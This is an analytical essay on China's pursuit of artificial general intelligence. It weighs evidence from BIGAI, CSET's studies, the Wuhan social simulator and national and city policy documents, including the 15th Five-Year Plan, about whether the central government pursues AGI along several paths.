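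In the 2026 study, BIGAI's researchers criticise FlagEval, from the Beijing Academy, and MMBench, which Shanghai AI Laboratory helped create, as inadequate for AGI because neither tests a system's values or its ability to set its own tasks. The criticism shows how little the institutes agree on what they are trying to build. But their technical approaches differ less than Zhu's speeches suggest, since BIGAI uses large language models in both ValuePlanner and TongGeometry.

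### What an institute's mission statement proves

Zhu's complaint that companies use the word AGI to raise money could also apply to him. According to CSET, he told high-level state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's celebrated nuclear weapons, missile and satellite programmes. A founder who wants public money has good reason to make that comparison. He may also believe it, since his interest in general intelligence predates the institute.

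BIGAI's language about AGI now also helps attract private investors. The brochure promotes several related companies, including one that is developing a chip specifically for AGI and has raised nearly 100 million yuan. Another makes expressive faces for robots, as a way for AGI to enter the real world, and is seeking 30 million yuan.

The officials' decisions are better evidence than the mission statement, because officials could hardly have misunderstood what Zhu was proposing when they supported it. The science ministry approved the State Key Laboratory more than two years after BIGAI began work, and Beijing's leaders mentioned Tong Tong in the city's 2025 work report. A Beijing key laboratory for AI safety and standards, which also appears in BIGAI's brochure, lists "super-alignment" among its goals, a term that usually means keeping control of AI that is more capable than the people who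 supervise it. Some officials were therefore willing to support explicit AGI research, which is stronger evidence of interest in AGI than a subsidy for large models.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, goes further. He calls BIGAI a flagship hub of a state-backed pursuit of AGI, and he considers that pursuit a top priority of the Party's technology planners. This is a fair description of what BIGAI tries to do, but it is harder to infer from the institute that AGI is a top priority, because its backers had other reasons to support it. They brought a famous scientist home from the United States, gained a place to train elite students, and could expect products for schools, hospitals and power companies.

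Beijing was also supporting the Academy, which had built its reputation on the kind of model that Zhu regards as a dead end. The city may have been deliberately backing several routes to AGI, or it may simply have been funding many kinds of AI research, as it usually does.

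## Do studies show that China pursues AGI along several paths?

The argument that China is deliberately backing several routes to AGI comes mainly from William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and their colleagues at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Hannas was formerly the CIA's senior expert on China for open-source analysis, which uses only public material. Between July 2022 and May 2025 the group published four studies: a survey of institutions, an analysis of scientific papers, a report on Chinese criticism of large language models, and a report on the city of Wuhan. Together they are good evidence that Chinese scientists work on several approaches to general AI and that the state funds some of this work, but much weaker evidence that the central government has a plan to reach human-level AI by these routes.

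### What each path should add

In the 2022 survey, Hannas and colleagues divided Chinese research into mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. By 2025 they also treated embodied AI as a major path, and large models had come to dominate machine learning.

Large models have broad abilities, but critics object that the models have no direct experience of the things they describe, need too much data and energy, and do not remember or reason as people do.

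Brain-inspired AI should add more efficient ways to learn and remember. One example is the spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons send a signal only when their input passes a threshold, as real neurons do. Most of these neurons are inactive at any moment, which saves energy. Some researchers also want to replace backpropagation, the standard training method, which traces an error back through the whole network and adjusts each setting. They prefer rules closer to how the brain strengthens connections between its cells, partly to reduce catastrophic forgetting. The most extreme version is whole-brain emulation, an attempt to copy a brain's wiring in software. Hannas and Chang date Chinese efforts to combine neuroscience and AI to at least 1999, long before the current enthusiasm for large models.

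A brain-computer interface links the brain's electrical signals to a machine. The combined system should include human intelligence, since the person supplies goals and judgement while the computer supplies memory and calculation. The clearest example in the 2022 survey is NeuraMatrix, a 2019 offshoot of Tsinghua University that aims to increase the mental abilities of healthy people. This goal is rather different from AGI because it would not require a machine as intelligent as a person.

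Embodied AI should add contact with the physical world. A language model learns the word "heavy" from other words, while a robot that lifts a box gets immediate feedback on its estimate of the weight. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the four studies, argues that such feedback should make a system less likely to invent facts. It adds that networked robots can share what they learn.

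Many Chinese scientists want to combine these approaches. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects general AI to need large models, brain-inspired AI and embodiment together. The neuroscientist Pu Muming thinks a language model can serve as a robot's brain. The "paths" may therefore be more like parts of one system than competing alternatives, and a scientist who wants AI to have a body or a better memory is not necessarily giving up on large models.

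### Counting institutions and papers

For the 2022 survey, Hannas and colleagues tried to find out who in China was taking what steps towards general AI. They chose organisations by their standing, achievements, publications and declared aims, using Chinese internet sources they judged reliable. The list has ten entries for each of the three areas but covers 29 organisations, because the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) appears twice. The researchers called it a seed list for a future monitoring system, not a full count. They concluded that China was vigorously pursuing general AI through complementary approaches with state backing.

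The list is a useful guide to who works on what, but its categories are loose. It lists BIGAI, whose founder rejects giant models, under compute-intensive "big data" research. It lists the Beijing Academy, which became famous for the giant model WuDao 2.0, under brain-inspired AI. Its entries for brain-computer interfaces include a Shanghai hospital centre that aims to treat depression and other illnesses.

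The state grants in the survey were modest. From incomplete data, Hannas and colleagues found 118 grants for brain-related AI research in 2018 and 2019 from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic science. The grants averaged about $116,000, although local authorities typically add their own money. The researchers left out two grants, of $10.2 million and $2.8 million, because they were unusually large. Both were for imaging and mapping the brain, which might help build brain-inspired AI but is also ordinary neuroscience.

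A search using the planned monitoring system's keywords could easily count routine work as a step towards AGI. The keywords include "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion", but also "common sense", "transfer learning" and "parameter", which appears in almost every paper on neural networks. They also include the relative strength index, a measure used by stock traders, probably because it shares the abbreviation RSI with recursive self-improvement. Hannas and colleagues described the keywords as a first attempt and were still trying to make them neither too broad nor too narrow.

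Their test case was Xiamen University, where Hugo de Garis had run an "artificial brain" project until 2011. They searched for signs that the university had returned to AGI, and found work on machine vision, a professor's remark about catastrophic forgetting, and joint papers with companies, including 93 with Tencent and 46 with Huawei. They acknowledged that they had not found a "hot" AGI programme, but called this "likely a distinction without a difference". The search was a weak test, because failing to find such a programme did not change their conclusion.

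The 2023 CSET study was more careful. It examined whether Chinese claims to be working towards general AI matched the papers Chinese scientists published between 2018 and 2022. The researchers sorted known weaknesses of machine learning into 12 topics, such as memory, reasoning, perception, embodiment and hardware. They searched journal databases and the internet in Chinese and English, and an expert judged the results. They then looked for more papers through authors' names, funding codes and conference proceedings. The first round produced about 500 papers, and the final collection had 850, by more than 2,000 authors.

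They drew four conclusions: China was actively researching general AI, a broad group of scientists took part, the research was most concentrated in Beijing, and foreign partners helped without driving the work. The third conclusion is sound, but its main figure may be too high. Five Beijing institutions supposedly account for 587 papers, or 70% of the total, but that number is the sum of the institutions' separate totals, so a paper with authors at two of them appears to count twice. Two of the five are CASIA and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and researchers often belong to both.

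CSET's researchers excluded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, face recognition and similar applications, which is a good answer to the complaint that broad search terms catch routine work. They also set aside many papers on brain-computer interfaces for a separate study. Only a few of that study's 4,078 papers had a specific AGI focus, which is poor support for treating the whole field as a path to AGI.

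But the researchers judged the remaining papers to be "precursors" to AGI, and the scientists who wrote them may not have seen them that way. A scientist can improve a robot's vision or a network's memory without being interested in human-level AI. Only 61 of the 850 papers were about AGI in general rather than a particular technical problem. CSET admits that outsiders could not reproduce the expert's selection. It also notes that the collection leaves out secret research and student theses, so the amount of relevant work could be larger.

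The study also does not compare China with other countries. It showed that Chinese scientists worked on every topic the researchers had linked to general AI, but the same is probably true of any country with a large AI research community. Ynetnews' *China takes the lead in AI research, prompting concerns over global competition* nevertheless treated the 850 papers as proof that China was ahead of the United States. A one-page summary from CSET stated that China was moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". Papers can show what scientists study, but a claim about state policy needs evidence of what officials order and fund.

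### Scientists who doubt large models

In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues examined the narrower question of what Chinese scientists think is wrong with large language models as a route to general AI, and how China is dealing with the problem. They used public statements, government announcements and papers from 2021 onwards. A keyword search of academic databases produced 35 papers, and web searches added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic. An expert read the other 63 and highlighted 24 that addressed the models' weaknesses.

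The public statements vary a good deal. Song-Chun Zhu, BIGAI's founder, compared the achievements of China's large models to climbing Everest when the goal is the Moon. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained that the models use too much data and computing power, reason poorly and fail to detect their own errors. Tang Jie, who founded the large-model company Zhipu, is a milder critic. He thought that scaling up the models "still has a long way to go" but would not be enough without embodiment. These remarks all concern models from 2024 or earlier.

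Hannas and colleagues concluded that major elements of China's AI community doubt that large models alone will lead to general AI and are considering or pursuing other routes. The statements they cite support this well. The 24 papers add less, because many are about improving large models rather than replacing them. One presents a more efficient way to adapt a model to new tasks, another surveys the problem of models inventing facts, and a third offers a way to control the text a model generates. A company that only wanted a better chatbot would have good reason to fund such research. Zhu is also an author of six of the papers, so a quarter of the examples come at least partly from one scientist's circle.

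Scientists' doubts do not establish state strategy, even when the scientists run state institutes, and directors of rival laboratories have an interest in saying that the popular method will fail. But the report also cites official documents, including point 11 of Beijing's 2023 measures, on new paths to general AI, and a 2024 plan from Beijing's Haidian district to develop embodied AI. The most important official source it cites is a March 2024 statement by Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, that China must explore general AI "in multiple ways". He listed embodied AI, groups of cooperating systems and combinations of human and machine intelligence.

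Wu's statement is the best evidence in the report that the several-paths idea had support in the national government, because it shows that a senior science official wanted a varied research programme. It leaves unclear how much money followed and whether Wu meant human-level AI by "general AI".

The comparison with the United States is the weakest part of the argument. Hannas and colleagues contrast China's variety with an American "monoculture" of large models, but their own evidence shows that the American government has also funded alternatives. They note in an endnote to the Wuhan report that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and other parts of the US defence department funded Zhu's work in America. The Washington Times (2025) describes an American company, Z Advanced Computing, whose brain-inspired method needs far less data and power than large models. In 2018 a Chinese official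 offered its founders $30 million for a fifth of the company if they moved its headquarters to China. They refused, and have since done work for the US government, including more than $2 million in work funded by the Air Force.

One possible defence of the report is that private investment matters more in the United States, where companies have put most of it into large models. The report quotes the Google researcher François Chollet's complaint that these models "sucked the oxygen out of the room". This fairly describes commercial spending, but Chinese companies have also invested heavily in large models. The proper comparison is therefore between the two governments' research programmes, and the report does not make it.

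### The Wuhan project

In May 2025 Hannas and colleagues claimed to have found the several-paths approach in use in one city, Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China. Their report examines how Wuhan was using AI in its economy and administration, and what this meant for AGI. It draws mostly on Chinese newspapers, government notices and institute websites. Because it is a case study, it has no search counts like those of the earlier studies. It concludes that the city is the test bed for an AI system that will learn from human activity, grow into AGI and eventually spread across China.

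In May 2021, CASIA, Huawei and Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone announced the Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform. The zone, also known as Optics Valley, hosts both the computing centre that supports the platform and Wuhan AI Research, an institute that CASIA set up with plans for 200 researchers. The effort centres on Zidong Taichu, a model that handles text, images and sound. Its developers say that version 3.0 has 100 billion parameters and comes closer to human understanding and reasoning.

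By September 2024 the computing centre was reportedly serving 300 companies and had helped to develop more than 200 AI applications. Users of the city's computing centres include a genetics institute that maps gene activity in tissue and a project that interprets satellite images. Hannas and colleagues think that such use will also make the AI more capable, because it will learn from real problems. They emphasise that a CASIA research centre describes its goal as "evolvable" AI for "open and complex environments", which they contrast with Western models that learn from static data. The centre is describing its aims rather than results. Zidong Taichu is itself a large model, and Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was inspired by OpenAI's GPT-3, so this half of the project is an odd example of an alternative to the American approach.

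The PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, led by Peking University, has been building the more unusual "large-scale social simulator" since it was founded in November 2022. Zhu is the institute's chief scientist. Version 1.0 of the simulator came out in October 2024, with help from Peking and Tsinghua universities, BIGAI and the Optics Valley zone.

The simulator is a virtual copy of Optics Valley. It uses real, anonymised data about 1.18 million people in an area of about 518 square kilometres, according to a September 2025 account from BIGAI and the Wuhan institute that reprints a promotional feature in *Science*. The developers create three layers of agents: citizens, organisations such as companies and schools, and governments. Each agent follows the design Zhu uses for Tong Tong. The agents interact through transport, services and the economy, and researchers watch what patterns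 emerge.

In principle, researchers could test whether a new hospital would shorten journeys for the zone's older residents by running the virtual city with and without the hospital and comparing the results. Zhu also wants to use the simulator to monitor population flows, and speaks of "early warning" in social governance. Hannas and colleagues reasonably worry that the same tool could help the authorities control public opinion.

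Zhu regards the simulator as AGI research too, because he thinks an intelligent agent has to develop in a society. Hannas and colleagues go further, describing a cycle in which the AI improves people's behaviour, learns from them and becomes better at governing. The developers describe simulated people who learn from one another in a model built with real data, but they give no evidence that the agents already act on Wuhan's real residents and learn from the results, as the cycle would require.

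The local government may have wanted the project simply to help develop the region. China Daily's *OVC works with Peking University on intelligent social governance* reported in April 2023 on a joint base for social simulation and general AI in Optics Valley. The base's plan has 31 main tasks through the end of 2027, with the stated purpose of contributing to high-quality regional development.

### Is a national rollout planned?

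Hannas and colleagues state that China plans to extend the Wuhan system nationwide. They infer this from several kinds of indirect evidence and do not cite an order, budget or timetable.

The most direct evidence of a planned wider rollout is a slogan on the website of Wuhan AI Research, "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country". But that institute develops the large model, not the social simulator, and any ambitious company might use a similar slogan to attract customers. Hannas and colleagues also note that Chinese governments usually try new technology in one place first, and that Wuhan has been the starting point for at least two other national projects. This makes a wider rollout possible if the project succeeds, but it doesn't show that one has been decided on, since a government that runs many pilots can choose not to expand some of them.

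They also cite the National Natural Science Foundation's guide for 2025 as confirmation that the state backs the simulator. The guide invites research on realistic simulations with many interacting agents, which would suit Zhu's team, but the passage they quote does not mention Wuhan or city governance. They call the document a guide for AGI research, but their December 2025 report gives what appears to be the same document a different title, "Explainable, Generalizable Next-Generation AI".

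Their remaining evidence is related work at other universities. Fudan University in Shanghai founded an institute for embodied AI in 2025, and 16 researchers at Tsinghua published a simulator for social experiments that February. Piao, Yan and Zhang (2026), a later Tsinghua article in *AgentSociety*, apparently describes the same simulator. The simulator's agents run on large language models, so it is hardly an alternative to such models. Tsinghua did contribute to the Wuhan simulator, but scientists in different cities commonly study the same subject, and they don't need a deployment plan to do so.

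In September 2025, BIGAI and the Wuhan institute described plans to simulate more of the world, which is different from installing the system in more Chinese cities. The simulator was then still limited to one urban area. The two institutes hoped to open it to researchers abroad and eventually to study how nations compete and cooperate.

There is better evidence that officials regard Optics Valley as a national model for using AI in local government. The zone contains a National Intelligent Social Governance Experimental Base. Peking University's *Professor Wang Dong’s Research Team Conducts Survey in Wuhan* (2025) describes a visit to define an "Optics Valley Model" for China's AI governance. Other cities that adopt this model may copy its community services or administrative methods without adopting Zhu's simulator or his theory of AGI.

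Recent news from Wuhan has been mostly about applications. In November 2025 Wuhan AI Research helped open a studio for a different kind of simulator, which models weather, rivers and water supplies (Wuhan University's *WHU and Wuhan AI Research launch AI-enhanced watershed simulator studio* (2025)). In February 2026 the city announced a three-year plan to create 225 AI products in six fields, including industry, education and health care, and to use AI more in running the city (GMT8 Press' *Wuhan initiates construction of a super large-scale AI city* (2026)). In its proposal for the city's own 15th Five-Year Plan, the city Party committee promises AI+ projects, large models for particular industries and a national base for testing AI applications, according to a summary on the brokerage site Webull. Wuhan therefore seems to have a national role, but mainly as a place to try out uses of AI.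 As of late 2026, there appears to have been no public order to extend the social simulator to other cities.

Hannas and colleagues wrote in the CSET report that Wuhan's computing capacity would reach 30 exaflops, or 30,000 petaflops, in 2025. The city's new target, from the February announcement, is just over 15,000 petaflops by 2028. The two figures may measure different things. The earlier one may also have been for all of Hubei province, since the headline of the article that CSET cites is about Hubei.

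### The authors' reply and outside views

In the December 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues answer the objection that most of these programmes are about applications by arguing that leading Chinese scientists and officials see no contradiction between practical AI and AGI. On this view, a factory robot earns money and also gathers the experience that a more general system needs. Funding factory robots therefore doesn't show that an official is uninterested in AGI.

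The studies offer some good evidence that China pursues AGI through embodied AI. In October 2024, China's National Library of Standards issued a guide that grades the development of embodied AI, with AGI as the top grade. Participants at a national conference in March 2025 called embodied AI an important technical path to AGI, and Wu Zhaohui and other senior scientists have made similar statements. A count of papers shows growing interest in embodied AI from 2023 onwards, led by Tsinghua with 43 papers, although such a count cannot separate robotics research from AGI research.

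Almost any spending on robots would fit this argument. If a subsidy for warehouse machines counts as support for AGI, no ordinary industrial policy could count against the claim. Hannas and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that embodiment will not lead automatically to AGI, and that it is hard to tell how much of the work will speed up AGI and how much will "simply lead to greater functionality for robots". They still describe Wuhan as the starting point of a nationwide simulator.

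Outside analysts see AGI as a smaller part of the same policies. In *Embodied AI*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) emphasise China's slow economy and ageing population. They write that leadership in embodied AI could "in theory" also put the country ahead in a race for AGI. In another report titled *Embodied AI*, from the German research institute MERICS, Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) list economic growth and military power among the benefits that policymakers see, and add AGI with the word "possibly" in brackets. Both reports are compatible with an interest in AGI, but they give reasons why China would support robots even if nobody in the government expected to achieve AGI.

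Hannas told The Washington Times in July 2025 that 30% to 40% of government spending on AGI may support paths other than large models. His estimate came from counting the funding items in official documents for 2024 and 2025, and he said that nobody knows the actual sums. One item might be a small university grant and another a large laboratory, so the count shows that officials fund a variety of research but not how they divide the money.

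## Do city programmes follow, lead or only echo the centre?

The claim that Wuhan's simulator will spread across China assumes that the state tries a technology in one city and then extends it to the rest. Some readers of Beijing's and Shanghai's policies on general AI make the same assumption, while others assume that the cities are carrying out an order from the centre. City officials may instead have adopted a fashionable term to attract investors and please their superiors. A city programme would be good evidence of what the centre wants if it followed an order, but very weak evidence if officials had only adopted the term.

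### Orders, trials and fashion

If cities carry out central orders, a national text should come first, and local texts should cite it and repeat its tasks. Provinces should also differ little from one another. Much of the Chinese state works this way because the Party appoints provincial leaders and can remove them.

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann describes a looser process, which he calls "experimentation under hierarchy". The centre sets a broad aim and lets some places try their own ways of reaching it. Central officials then choose what worked, revise it and extend it to the whole country, a process Chinese officials call moving "from point to surface" (由点到面). One example is the special economic zones of the 1980s, which opened to foreign investors before the rest of China did. In this account, a city's policy is a trial only if central officials are watching it and might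 adopt it. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined several hundred such trials and found that most took place in areas richer than average and that local officials made unusual efforts to make them succeed. A good result in Beijing or Shanghai may therefore be weak evidence that the same policy would work in a poorer province.

Officials also compete for promotion. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in 2012. They found no sign that growth decided who rose in the Party's Central Committee, and found that personal connections played a larger role. On either view, an ambitious official has little to lose by putting the leadership's latest phrase in the title of a local plan. Investment is another motive. Yu (2026),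 in *China's Approach to AI*, describes provinces and cities that compete for talent and put money into whichever high-tech sectors the centre has named.

| | Cities carry out orders | Cities run trials | Cities borrow a term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | National text comes first | Local policy comes before the detailed national one | Many places use the term soon after a leader does |
| Content | Same tasks and targets as the national text | Real differences between places | New title, familiar projects |
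| What happens later | Cities report results upwards | The centre assesses the trials and extends some of them | The term fades when the slogan changes |

A programme can fit more than one category. A mayor may follow an instruction, hope that ministers will copy his methods and use the programme to attract companies, all at the same time.

### The Politburo's sentence and Beijing's reply

At its quarterly meeting on the economy and society, the Politburo said that officials should attach importance to developing general AI, foster an innovation ecosystem, and attach importance to guarding against risks (要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险). State media published a summary of the meeting on 28 April 2023. South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* immediately reported this as a statement about AGI, which the newspaper explained as a more powerful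 version of current AI.

Beijing released a public draft of its measures within weeks of the Politburo readout. Johnson dates the final text to 23 May, 25 days after the readout and a week before the city announced it. Heide treats Beijing's documents as guidelines for implementing the Politburo's shift. The timing supports him, and so does the wording, since the city took up the readout's term, its innovation ecosystem and its concern with risk.

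The Politburo can't have supplied much of the content, though. Its sentence names no agency, deadline or technology, while Beijing's measures have 21 points, down to the software that connects a model to a chip. Officials could hardly have worked all that out in under a month. Beijing's industry bureau had already promised in February to support a local rival to ChatGPT, and the city had been backing an institute with "general AI" in its name since 2020. Officials probably had most of the policy already, and the Politburo gave them a title and political cover for it.

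The cities could even have influenced the centre. The Party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai both sit on the Politburo, so they could have told their colleagues what their cities were planning before the meeting endorsed general AI. Publication dates can't rule this out. They do show that Beijing's officials moved very quickly once the sentence was public, but the officials would have done so whether they were following the centre or eager to impress it.

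### The ministry's call and the provinces

The next national step came on 28 August 2023, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened its call for projects in "future industries". The notice has a separate task list for each of its four fields. It includes general AI alongside the metaverse, which suggests that officials saw general AI as one promising industry among several.

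The general AI list is about large models and what they need. It begins with chips, computing clusters and data, with a 2025 target of 10 terabytes of general text and 100 million image-caption pairs. It then covers models for language, speech, vision and combinations of these. The language model was to do well on more than 30 benchmarks with few or no examples to learn from, and to be used in car dashboards, robots or voice assistants. The vision model was to have more than 100 billion parameters, and the combined model a trillion. The listed applications are in manufacturing, public services and science.

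For one task, the ministry wanted software to manage AI's risks, including three sets of safety tests and at least ten methods of detecting or preventing harm. It named poisoned training data, bias and illegal content as dangers, but did not mention loss of control over a very capable system.

This list has no task for general agents or brain-inspired AI, although it would have been an obvious place for them if central officials had been treating Beijing's measures as a trial of new routes to general AI. The notice puts embodied AI in the list for humanoid robots, where developers were to build a robot's "brain" from a large model. The overlap between the ministry and Beijing is in computing power, data, models and applications, which almost any policy for large models would include.

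The notice also gave provinces a practical reason to use the term, because officials who wanted a place on the national list now had to find local projects they could present as general AI. Each province could nominate up to 15 projects in each of the four fields by 30 November, and the ministry asked the nominating authorities to add their own money and support. Areas already designated as state pilot zones for AI applications, including Beijing, Shanghai's Pudong district and Wuhan, could each nominate three more.

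Two provinces held competitions that December, which Johnson describes as ways of turning the Party's frontier goals into results. The "Tongzhi Cup" in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, drew more than 120 companies, and the organisers also launched a centre for combining general AI with industry. Ulanqab is in one of the state's eight national computing hubs, and Apple and Huawei have invested in its data centres, so the city had good reason to welcome a contest that brought in AI companies.

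A few days later, Anhui province and the Chinese Computer Federation held a national competition in the city of Wuhu, with more than 300 teams. Winners could get financing and publicity, and in some cases provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up their projects in Anhui. The competition was part of Anhui's own three-year plan for general AI, for 2023 to 2025. The condition on the subsidies suggests that the province mainly wanted companies and jobs, because the winners' location would matter much less if its main goal were a scientific breakthrough.

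Both events were also named as contests for innovative applications of general AI. The provinces were rewarding products that people could build in 2023, although some teams may also have done serious research. The centre could have learned little from these contests about how to reach human-level AI.

The same pattern appears inside Beijing. Shijingshan District's *石景山区促进人工智能大模型产业发展行动计划（2024—2025年）*, a draft plan for large models, begins by citing decisions of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, then names the city's 2023 implementation plan as the policy it will carry out. It also links large models to the district's own programme of urban renewal and industrial change, which aims to make Shijingshan a landmark of the capital's revival. The district was both following orders and pursuing its own interests. The plan's title refers to "large models" rather than "general AI",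 although it implements the same city policy as the measures on general AI.

### What the State Council adopted in August 2025

The sequence is much clearer for the slogan AI+. The premier mentioned the AI+ initiative in March 2024. The city of Beijing issued its own AI+ plan that July, as the title of CSET's translation shows, and the State Council issued national instructions in August 2025. The city therefore followed the centre in using the slogan but wrote a detailed policy more than a year before the centre did.

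Those national instructions do not contain the term general AI. The Chinese text covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, along with the computing power, data and skills they require. The closest passage is in the paragraph on models, where officials promised to support basic theory and 多路径技术探索. CSET translates this as "multi-path technology exploration" in its English version of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The phrase could cover the routes to general AI in Beijing's measures, but it could equally mean different ways to make a chatbot less expensive.

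Johnson reads the instructions very differently. He argues that local pilots on AGI had by then become national strategy, and that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". His conclusion depends on counting AI agents and large models as AGI. He also treats the 通用大模型, or general large models, that officials discussed at a ministry meeting in June 2025 as AGI. In that term, 通用 distinguishes models for all sorts of users from models for a single industry, and every company with a public chatbot has such a model. His history of the local programmes is useful, but the State Council did not adopt their most distinctive term when it had the chance.

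The Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025 doesn't establish that the centre seeks AGI. Johnson calls Xi's remarks there a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as an attainable goal, partly because Xi spoke of seizing the initiative and winning an advantage. But Xi was speaking about AI as a whole, and he called for breakthroughs in basic theory, high-end chips and basic software. The headline of the official readout includes an instruction to give prominence to applications (突出应用导向). CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) summarises his priorities as superiority in AI, better domestic chips and software, and the use of AI to speed up science.

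Johnson also notes that Shanghai published its general AI call around the time of this session, and reads the two together as a sign of growing confidence among top leaders. The call is dated 17 April and the session took place on 25 April, so Shanghai's officials were not responding to the session. They may have known it was coming, but a call with five technical directions would have taken more than a few days to prepare.

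The absence of a word from an instruction about applications is only modest evidence. Officials who hoped for human-level AI might still have left it out of a document meant for hospitals, farms and factories. The omission is stronger evidence against the idea that the centre was assessing local general AI programmes as trials, because the State Council did ask for trials of another kind. At the end of the instructions, it told regions to suit their AI+ work to local conditions and promised to sum up good practice and spread it when the time was right, which is the process Heilmann describes.

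Chongqing responded to AI+ by obeying the centre while trying to look keener than other places. The State Council wanted more than 70% take-up of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. In its AI+ plan of December 2025, Chongqing cited the national document by number and promised more than 70% by 2026, a year early, and more than 80% by 2027. Its July 2026 plan kept to the national figure of 90% for 2030.

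The State Council's instructions did not define the rate, so it is unclear what these percentages measure. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati considers the figures aspirational and reports that some observers regard them as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. A city therefore risks little by promising to meet such a target early.

### Which national document used the term first?

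Sources disagree on whether the 15th Five-Year Plan was the first national policy document to mention AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), from a research firm that follows Chinese policy, calls it the first consequential one to do so. AI Safety in China calls it the first major national document to use the term since a Politburo study session in 2023. In the forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, someone replied that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017.

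| Document | Issued by | How it uses 通用人工智能 |
|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, July 2017 | State Council | Once, in a research topic on mathematical models and theories |
| Readout, April 2023 | Politburo | In one sentence asking officials to attach importance to it |
| Future-industries call, August 2023 | Industry ministry | As one of four fields, with its own task list |
| AI+ opinions, August 2025 | State Council | Not at all |
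| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress | In one clause on exploring development paths |

The forum reply is right about the wording. Trivium China's claim holds only if a passing research topic doesn't count as a mention, or if the 2017 plan was not consequential, which is hard to argue because that plan set China's AI goals for 2030. AI Safety in China is closer to correct, but the 2023 meeting was the Politburo's regular meeting on the economy, not a study session, and the industry ministry used the term four months later. The 2026 plan can fairly be called the first five-year plan to include general AI. It also seems to be the first broad national plan to treat general AI as something to explore in its own right, not just as the subject of some mathematics.

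The person who started the forum discussion later argued that this matters because the 2017 document was not a five-year plan. Priorities in a five-year plan usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders, so they should attract more resources. On this view, more concrete policies should have followed within months. The argument is sensible for priorities with numerical targets, such as the 110 gigawatts of nuclear power in the same plan. It is less convincing for general AI, because it would be hard to judge which provincial leader had done best at exploring its development paths.

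So far the prediction has not done well in Beijing and Shanghai, which should have been the quickest to respond. Shanghai's digital economy plan mentions general AI, but the two cities' main AI programmes in 2026 were about AI+, AI for science and agents, even though general AI had just appeared in the highest-ranking document to mention it yet. This is roughly what one would expect if city officials choose programme titles based on what the centre stresses most.

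### From "new paths" to "development paths"

The best evidence that Beijing led the centre is that the five-year plan's wording closely resembles the city's. Johnson quotes the city's 2023 measures as calling for 探索通用人工智能新路径, "explore new paths for general AI". The clause in the plan, as printed in the legislature's gazette, 全国人民代表大会常务委员会公报, is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". The two phrases differ only in that the plan has "development" (发展) where the city has "new" (新).

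The ten shared characters are weak evidence of copying. Six of them are the term for general AI, which the Politburo had used before Beijing issued its measures. "Explore" (探索) is one of the most common verbs in Chinese policy, and officials use it for things they want to try without committing to them. Elsewhere in the five-year plan, they use it for spring and autumn school holidays, longer research grants and new forms of smart products. "Path" (路径) is hardly distinctive either, as the entry on nuclear fusion calls for tests of whether several technical paths are feasible.

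The State Council's AI+ opinions are a nearer source than Beijing for the plan's paragraph on models, which closely follows theirs. Both paragraphs begin with basic theory and model architecture, and both contain the sentence 加快研究更加高效的模型训练和推理方法 (speed up research into more efficient methods of training and running models). They also use identical words to call for a system for evaluating what models can do. But where the opinions support exploring multiple technical paths, the plan refers to exploring paths to general AI. The drafters probably worked from the State Council's text and made its vague phrase more specific.

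Beijing's measures may have been one reason the plan's drafters added general AI. The city had linked general AI to general agents, embodied AI and brain-inspired AI. The first half of the plan's sentence on general AI encourages agents and embodied AI, along with swarm intelligence and models that combine text, images and other data. The plan's entry on brain science also calls for "brain-inspired general intelligent systems". Three years earlier, this combination appeared in Beijing's point 11 and in few other official documents.

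But the centre had much of this material long before Beijing's measures. In its 2017 plan, the State Council listed swarm and brain-inspired intelligence among the breakthroughs it wanted by 2030 (DigiChina translation). The same scientists advise the city, the ministries and the Politburo, so all three can get an idea from them rather than from one another. BIGAI, for instance, has both city and ministry backing.

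The city and the centre therefore most likely drew on a common source, and stock phrasing probably accounts for most of the exact match. Beijing may well have helped make the idea respectable. Showing that the centre adopted it from the city would require a drafting record, an official assessment of Beijing's results or a statement crediting those results, and none has come to light.

### How strong is the clause?

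The term's meaning is also disputed in this clause. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), a report on the draft plan, uses "artificial general intelligence" in English. In DigiChina's forum, Johanna Costigan prefers "general-purpose AI", for much the same reason as CSET's translators, while Paul Triolo uses "artificial general intelligence" without comment. Xinhua is China's state news agency, but its choice of words doesn't settle the meaning any more than the choice Beijing's translators made.

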